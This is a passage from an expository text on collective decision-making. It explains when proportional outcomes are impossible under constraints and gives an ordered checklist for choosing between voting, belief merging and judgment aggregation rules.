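Sometimes the constraint rules out every proportional result. Chingoma, Grandi and Novaro give an example in which two voters must fund exactly one of two projects. Each voter wants a different project and opposes the other. As half of the electorate, each should decide whether to fund one of the projects, but whichever project wins, one voter gets their way on both decisions and the other on neither. Their proposal therefore lets voters complain only if the group could change the decisions those voters are entitled to make and still have a permitted result. Here, changing one decision would fund both projects or neither, so the losing voter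 has no valid complaint.

Judgment aggregation can describe all these problems, but guarantees that hold in the special cases do not automatically hold in the general framework. A group that wants proportional representation therefore has a reason to treat its decision as a committee election or a set of independent questions, if the problem allows it.

### Questions to ask about a new problem

The following questions are in order, because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary.

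1. **Do we know which questions we need to answer?** If not, belief merging can combine the available information. If some questions belong to one person, take that person's answers as fixed.
2. **Do we need only one winner from a short list?** If so, hold an ordinary vote. Use rankings if people can compare most of the options, and approvals if they can't. If the group also has to publish reasons, the reasons become further questions and the problem is one of judgment aggregation.
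3. **If we need a combination, how many combinations are possible?** Count them after applying the budget and any other limits. If there are only a few, people can vote on whole combinations, and the ballots will show which parts they want together.
4. **If there are too many to list, does what people want on one question depend on the result of another?** If it does, decide the questions in a sensible order or use conditional ballots. If it doesn't, separate questions lose much less information.
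5. **Do any rules link the answers?** If not, vote on each question separately. If so, write the rules down as constraints and use judgment aggregation. Decide whether each rule applies to individual ballots or only to the result, and what a blank answer means.
6. **Should the result reflect the majority or give every large group a share?** For a majority result, choose among rules such as the median and ranked-agenda rules. For a proportional one, check whether the constraint is a matroid before relying on PAV or a similar rule.
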